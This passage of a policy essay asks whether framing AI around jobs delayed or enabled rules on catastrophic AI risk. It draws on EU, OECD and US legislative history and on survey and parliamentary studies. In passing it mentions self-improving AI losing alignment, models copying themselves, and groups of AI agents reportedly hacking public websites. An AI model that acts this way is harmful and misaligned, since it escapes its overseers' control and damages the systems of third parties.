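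Jobs and ethics also went to different groups. *The Future of Work* (Servoz, 2019), a report on automation, opens with the words "Don't panic", and a separate expert group studied labour markets. But Servoz thanked colleagues in DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, for help with his final text. The same department ran the expert group on AI ethics and later drafted the AI Act. Its officials could evidently handle both subjects in the same year. Neither the Servoz report nor the labour market group seems to have contributed to the later rules on advanced models.

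### The experts' argument about general AI

The Commission appointed its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published that December, listed artificial consciousness, machines that make moral judgments, and general AI that improves itself in a short section on longer-term concerns. According to a footnote on the last of these, a system that designs its own, more powerful successor might lose its alignment with human values, even if the original designers had built those values in carefully.

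The draft said the probability might be very low and the harm very high, and it called for Europe to spend money on reducing the uncertainty. The White House had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from similar premises in 2016.

But the section opened with a warning that the group's members had not agreed on it. Smuha (2019), the group's former coordinator, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that members argued about general AI until the last hour of the last meeting. Most accepted that someone should assess long-term risks, but they disagreed about whether general AI was one.

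Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. The group adopted its texts by consensus, so members who were willing to withdraw had considerable leverage. The final guidelines of April 2019 kept one paragraph, which calls for regular assessments of long-term concerns, and a footnote recording that many members thought strong AI unrealistic. The seven requirements for trustworthy AI included nothing on the subject.

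Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group who had worked on the section, wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. That is slightly too strong, given the surviving paragraph. Haggstrom (2019) wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that he had helped Metzinger with text left out of the final version, and that he shared his disappointment.

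The jobs framing is hard to find in any of this. A disagreement among people who worked professionally on AI ethics stopped the long-term section. Klöver and Fanta count 26 industry representatives among the 52 members and blame them for deleting the "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never allow. But the two people they name as objecting to the long-term section were academics, and Smuha recalls that opinion on general AI often didn't follow the divide between companies, campaigners and universities. Nobody reports that a member wanted to use the space for employment.

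### Why the AI Act first left out general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with no rules for general-purpose models. European product-safety law offers a simple explanation. It works in roughly three steps:

1. The maker states what the product is for.
2. The law sorts products by how dangerous that use is.
3. Makers of the dangerous kinds must test them and keep records before selling them.

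The Commission's proposal regulated AI by its intended use, according to the law firm CMS. Kutterer (2024) reports in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI* that the Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to count as high-risk, and used this estimate to answer critics who feared overregulation.

If one company had built a large language model and a second had used it to rank job applicants, the second would have had to meet the high-risk rules, because hiring was on the Commission's list of high-risk uses. The law had no category for a model without a particular use, so the first company's model would have been outside those rules even if it could help with hiring, medical advice and malware.

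If the Commission had never mentioned automation, a law that sorts AI by use would still have had this gap. If it had written a licensing law for developers, the gap would probably not have appeared, however worried it was about jobs. Product-safety law is therefore a much better explanation than the jobs framing. (Work does appear in the proposal, as a place where software might treat people unfairly. Job losses do not.)

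Timing also played a part. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* points out that few members of the public had heard of foundation models in April 2021. Specialists had, since GPT-3 was almost a year old. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, says in Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that it told the Commission about the gap in August 2021.

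Legislators then closed it in stages:

- In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the member states' negotiations, added an article on general-purpose AI. It mostly confirmed that such systems were exempt unless someone gave them a use that the law covered.
- In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, the member states agreed a text with some duties for general-purpose systems, still tied to high-risk uses.
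- In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the makers of foundation models themselves.
- In December 2023 negotiators agreed stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ calculations of training. Their makers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

The agreement nearly failed. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy did not support the proposed compromise days before the final talks. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, recalls that doubts lasted until the member states' ambassadors approved the text in February 2024.

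Germany and France were protecting an industry, since both had young companies building large models. Germany's economics ministry had also argued publicly for regulating uses of AI rather than the technology, which was the principle behind the 2021 proposal. Germany's resistance therefore does not clearly support the delay view, even though the country had the labour ministry's observatory.

The final law does mention loss of control. A recital (an introductory passage explaining the law's purpose) lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified, including models that copy themselves and unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent. The wording about control is almost identical to that of the Bletchley Declaration. European legislators seem to have taken the idea from the 2023 summits rather than from their own experts' 2018 footnote.

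In 2023 the EU already had a bill to which it could add rules on catastrophic risk, while Britain and the United States did not. It built on two and a half years of work on product rules to create binding duties, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models and fine their makers. This is probably the best example anywhere of early AI policy enabling later policy on catastrophic risk, but the early policy was about product safety rather than jobs.

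### What the Hiroshima process took from the OECD

The OECD probably did more official research on automation than any government. In a 2018 study of 32 countries, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini found that 14 per cent of jobs were highly automatable and another 32 per cent could change a great deal. The German labour ministry later paid for an OECD research programme on AI and work. On 6 November 2023, four days after the Bletchley summit ended, the OECD again called for more training and lifelong learning.

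The OECD's AI principles came from a different part of the organisation, the committee on the digital economy, advised by an expert group. Member countries adopted them in May 2019. The text sets out five principles for AI systems, including one on robustness, security and safety. It also makes five recommendations to governments, the fourth of which is to prepare workers for a changing labour market. The 2019 text doesn't mention general AI or the possibility of people permanently losing control of AI.

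G7 leaders began the Hiroshima process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, to agree on how to handle generative AI. The OECD surveyed the seven governments for the process and reported the results. On 30 October the G7 published guiding principles and a code of conduct with 11 actions for companies developing advanced AI, and presented both as building on the OECD's principles.

The code's general commitments, including those on transparency, security and accountability, resemble the OECD's, but its list of dangers for companies to consider does not. That list includes the possibility that a model could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that it could copy itself or train other models. The list most closely matches the commitments that American companies had made at the White House that July.

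Ideas also travelled in the other direction. When the OECD revised its principles in May 2024, it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that behave in undesired ways. Since 2025 it has also collected companies' reports on how they follow the Hiroshima code. The G7 had good reasons to use the OECD, which already had agreed principles and staff who knew the officials in each capital. The OECD's automation estimates had no obvious use in this work. The only visible contribution from the labour side is the German department's part in the code, which has not been described.

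### What three cases can prove

| | Main frame | Early AI body | First body or rule on catastrophic risk | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Growth, with work as a strong second theme | Labour ministry's AI observatory, 2020 | The EU's rules for general-purpose models | The observatory's parent department joined the AI Act talks |
| European Union | Safe products and competitiveness | Expert group on AI, 2018 | AI Act rules on systemic risk, agreed in December 2023 | Legislators amended a product-safety bill |
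| OECD | Trustworthy AI and growth, with separate work on jobs | Expert group on AI, 2018 | Support for the G7's Hiroshima code, October 2023 | The G7 built on the 2019 principles |

Germany was slower than the EU, which fits the delay view, and its labour ministry reappeared in later policy, which fits the enabling view. Both patterns are weak evidence. The cases aren't independent, since Germany helped to write the EU's law, belongs to the OECD and paid for some of the OECD's research. Germany also had less need to write its own rules because the EU was writing them.

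The outcome also has too many possible causes. The three differ in their legal powers, their AI companies, their experts and the ministries in charge, as well as in how they talked about jobs. Suppose that four such factors had no influence, and that a coin toss decided whether each was present in each place. The chance that at least one would match the outcome in all three is 1 − (7/8)⁴, or about 41 per cent.

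## Whether attention to one AI risk displaces attention to another

Comparing countries can't show whether a minister who gives more time to AI's effect on jobs gives less to the risk of losing control of AI. If so, the jobs framing crowded out the other risk, and the view that it delayed policy on catastrophic risk becomes much stronger. The view that it enabled such policy depends on nearly the opposite, that people who begin to worry about one effect of AI become readier to worry about the next. If attention to jobs neither reduces nor increases attention to other risks, it is more plausible that the framing mattered little.

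### The complaint that Bletchley neglected jobs

In 2023 critics of the Bletchley summit argued that fear of catastrophe was pushing jobs off the agenda, the reverse of the delay view's complaint. City AM's *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point*, by the organisers of a conference on the future of work, complained just before the summit that Rishi Sunak had overlooked workplaces when he set out his plans. A writer for ConservativeHome argued afterwards that the focus on frontier AI came "at the expense of" concerns such as unemployment and inequality, and that policymakers should leave existential risk to philosophers.

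The critics were right about the programme, since three of the summit's four round tables on risk covered misuse, unexpected leaps in capability and loss of control, and only one covered AI's effects on society. But the City AM article also describes the summit drawing attention to jobs. The summit had prompted fringe events around the country, including the organisers' own, and senior ministers had approached research organisations directly. The science department had publicly accepted that disruption to work needed urgent attention too. The summit seems to have given some of its critics who worked on jobs a larger audience.

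### What headlines about extinction do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three survey experiments, run between February and June 2024, had 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. A control group read nothing, while the others read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in the writing would not affect the answers.

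Participants then rated various harms. Compared with the control group, those who had read about existential risk answered as follows. (A small p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation. These are adjusted, because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses.)

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
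| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| How much immediate harms would matter | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| How likely immediate harms are within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of these results looks like displacement. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the effect disappeared in the larger third study. The first study pointed slightly the other way, because the same headlines also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm. That result was also weaker when tested again. Job loss was among the immediate harms that worried people most, whatever they had read.

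The experiments tested how reading about extinction affects concern about harms such as job loss. The delay view is about the reverse effect, in which concern about jobs reduced concern about loss of control. One group read only about immediate harms, so someone could probably test that effect with Hoes and Gilardi's public data, but the article gives regression results only for the headlines about existential risk.

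The larger problem is that participants can rate every risk ten out of ten, while ministers have to divide limited time among risks. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore concludes too quickly from this study that the distraction claim is simply untrue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, is more careful. It counts the study as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

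### How state legislators responded to emails

Legislators are closer to the people the delay view is about. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Schiff, who coded the federal AI documents of 2016 to 2020, ran a field experiment on state legislators with Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. They worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Each office received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar. Some messages told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and some only described the think tank. Some also stressed economic and technological competition, while others stressed ethics.

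The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. It found that expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the plain description, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Legislators of both parties were as interested in the ethics frame as in the economics frame.

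The ethical messages did no worse than the economic ones, as they should have if seeing AI as an economic issue had made politicians ignore everything else. This is moderately good evidence against the delay view, because it comes from real legislators before 2023. However, one of the ethical stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. A story about a system nobody had yet built might have done much worse, and the published descriptions mention no message about loss of control. Also, no office had to choose between two messages.

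Legislatures engaged more if they had more staff and resources, or if their states had done little on AI before. The first finding suggests that capacity limits attention to AI more than framing does. A legislature that meets for one month a year may not have time to consider either AI's effect on jobs or the risk of losing control of AI.

Members of Congress also added new concerns about AI without dropping old ones. In the Twitter posts on AI that Schiff collected from 2017 to 2019, the ethics frame spread while the competition frame, about rivalry with other countries, grew from almost nothing to about a quarter of posts. The innovation frame kept its share, at between 20 and 50 per cent in most weeks. But posting takes very little time, so these figures may not show whether the concerns compete for attention in more time-consuming work.

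### Work in parliamentary debate

*Meeting the Coming Wave* bears more directly on the delay view because it studies parliamentary speeches, which use up official time. For the paper, the political scientists Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for words connected with AI and automation left 19,411 speeches, and they used a language model to identify the 5,317 that linked AI to work. The model's relevance labels matched a human coder's on 97.8 per cent of 538 speeches.

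AI's share of all speeches rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026. The part of that debate concerned with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Multiplying the two gives the share of parliamentary debate that each subject took:

| Subject | 2023 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and work | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| AI, all other subjects | 0.87% | 1.13% |

Parliamentary speech about AI and work tripled while speech about AI's other effects grew by nearly a third, so attention to jobs did not displace attention to the rest of AI. The Bletchley summit probably did not reduce attention to jobs for long either, since the share of AI debate about work nearly doubled in the following years.

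This is still weak evidence on loss of control. "All other subjects" covers everything from deepfakes to data centres, along with some speeches that the search picked up by mistake, and talk of loss of control could have shrunk within it. Two issues can also grow together while one holds the other back. Write L for attention to loss of control, J for attention to jobs and A for general political interest in AI. Then, roughly,

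L = a × A − c × J,

where a is how much of the general interest reaches loss of control and c is the strength of crowding out. Suppose a committee spends ten hours on AI one year, four of them on jobs and six on loss of control. The next year it spends 30 hours, 18 on jobs and 12 on loss of control. Time for loss of control has doubled, but it might have grown more if jobs had not taken so much of the increase.

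Chueri and Törnberg classed 55.2 per cent of politicians' proposed responses to AI and work as enablement and investment, such as help for firms that adopt AI or public money for infrastructure. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 per cent, training 20.6 per cent, and compensation, which includes unemployment insurance and a basic income, 2.3 per cent.

A politician who connects AI with work is therefore more likely to promote AI than to propose help for the people it displaces. The British MPs who complained in 2019 that the country had too few robots had the same attitude. This suggests such politicians might delay policy on catastrophic risk by protecting the industry, rather than by spending their time on retraining and income support. But the cause of that delay would be hope for growth, which could have the same effect even if nobody mentioned jobs.

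The minority who saw AI as a threat to work mostly wanted to regulate or restrict it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view described AI as a threat, while parties of the right, including the radical right, mentioned opportunity in 80 to 86 per cent of theirs. Governing parties favoured adoption more than opposition parties did. The phrase "jobs framing" therefore covers two opposing attitudes, fear of job loss and hope for AI's opportunities, and only the fear seems likely to produce allies for restraining AI developers.

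Chueri and Törnberg have no data from before 2023, when the delay is supposed to have happened, and they did not code speeches for loss of control. They also measured what politicians said, which may differ from what governments did.

### Jobs bills and frontier bills in 2026

Since 2025, job loss has returned as an issue in American politics while bills on frontier AI have multiplied. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers had cited AI for 142,393 job cuts by early December 2026, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025. This period is a rough test of displacement, because if politicians could attend to only one large AI problem at a time, interest in frontier AI should have fallen.

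Congressional attention to AI risk rose in September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risk. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that several new bipartisan efforts on AI appeared within a week and older proposals revived. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, citing incidents in which groups of AI agents had hacked public websites. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a bill to require a "kill switch" that a person could operate.

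Lawmakers introduced jobs bills in the same weeks. Senator Mark Kelly's office announced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Under the act, the companies that benefit most from AI would pay into a trust fund for workers. In October Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes Wyden's bill as one of a series of bills, many of them about training.

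By early December there were also three broad bills on frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

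The lead sponsors of the two kinds of bill are mostly different people. Hawley is an exception, since in November 2025 he and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a bill to make companies report layoffs caused by AI. Blumenthal is a partial exception. In 2023 he took a warning about extinction to be about employment, and three years later he was asking for a vote on a bill about frontier risks. His concern about jobs clearly didn't prevent him from taking up frontier risks, though one career is too little evidence to conclude that it led him to do so.

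The coalitions differ too. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes the heads of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, the civil rights leader Al Sharpton, and a former commissioner of labour statistics. AI company staff and hacking incidents gave the frontier bills their momentum that autumn. At least one supporter of Kelly's bill, Gina Raimondo, had worked on both issues. She was commerce secretary when her department set up the AI Safety Institute.

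The existence of separate coalitions best fits the third view. The same advances in AI frightened workers and safety researchers at about the same time, and each group found its own allies among legislators. The equation above also applies here, so rapid growth in overall interest in AI could have hidden some crowding out.

Fear of job loss can lead to limits on AI itself, which gives some support to the enabling view. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs over a decade. A few months later he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. *Meeting the Coming Wave* cites the proposal as part of the new politics of AI and work. Such a moratorium would slow frontier development whatever its sponsors' reasons, and someone worried about losing control of AI might well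 vote for it.

Warnings about jobs may also interest the public more than warnings about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long, while messages about nearer harms, such as disruption to employment, raise concern. Ten months later, warnings of extinction did move some members of Congress, though it is too early to say how long the effect will last.

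### Crowded official time

Attention to one AI risk could displace attention to another among voters and journalists, who can follow only so many issues, or within a legislature or ministry, which may have too few hours and staff even for the issues it accepts as important. The view that focusing on jobs delayed policy on catastrophic risk depends more on displacement within government, but most of the evidence concerns public attention or signs of interest that take officials almost no effort.

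In September 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House of Representatives would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election, according to Solender. This held up both jobs bills and frontier bills. Johnson's stated reason was that Congress should not smother American innovation, and President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Neither argued that Congress had to deal with unemployment first.

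Jobs and loss of control don't compete much for attention in Congress until a bill reaches the floor. In the Senate, bills on unemployment benefits normally go to the Finance Committee and bills on AI testing to the Commerce Committee. This fits agenda-setting theory, which holds that specialists work in parallel and that attention is scarce mainly at the top. Even on the floor, loss of control competes mainly with subjects other than AI. In early 2026, more than 98 per cent of speeches in the 33 parliaments were on those other subjects, so both AI issues could have received much more time without taking it from each other.

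Crowding out is more plausible inside a body with a fixed amount of time or staff for AI. A summit with four round tables has to drop one subject to add another. An office with ten people and targets for business adoption, like some that governments founded before 2023, can study loss of control only if somebody stops other work. This could soon matter in Congress too, where Lieu has privately proposed a select committee on AI that could put jobs and frontier risks before the same members. They might notice connections that separate committees miss, or they might spend most of their hearings on whichever subject their voters mention more.

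Official diaries, committee hours and staff assignments from 2016 to 2022 would be the best evidence on what happened before ChatGPT. Researchers could also run a new experiment, emailing half of a group of legislators' offices about AI and jobs, then emailing all of them a month later about loss of control. If the offices that received the first message opened the second less often than the others did, that would be evidence of crowding out, while a higher rate would be evidence that attention had spread.
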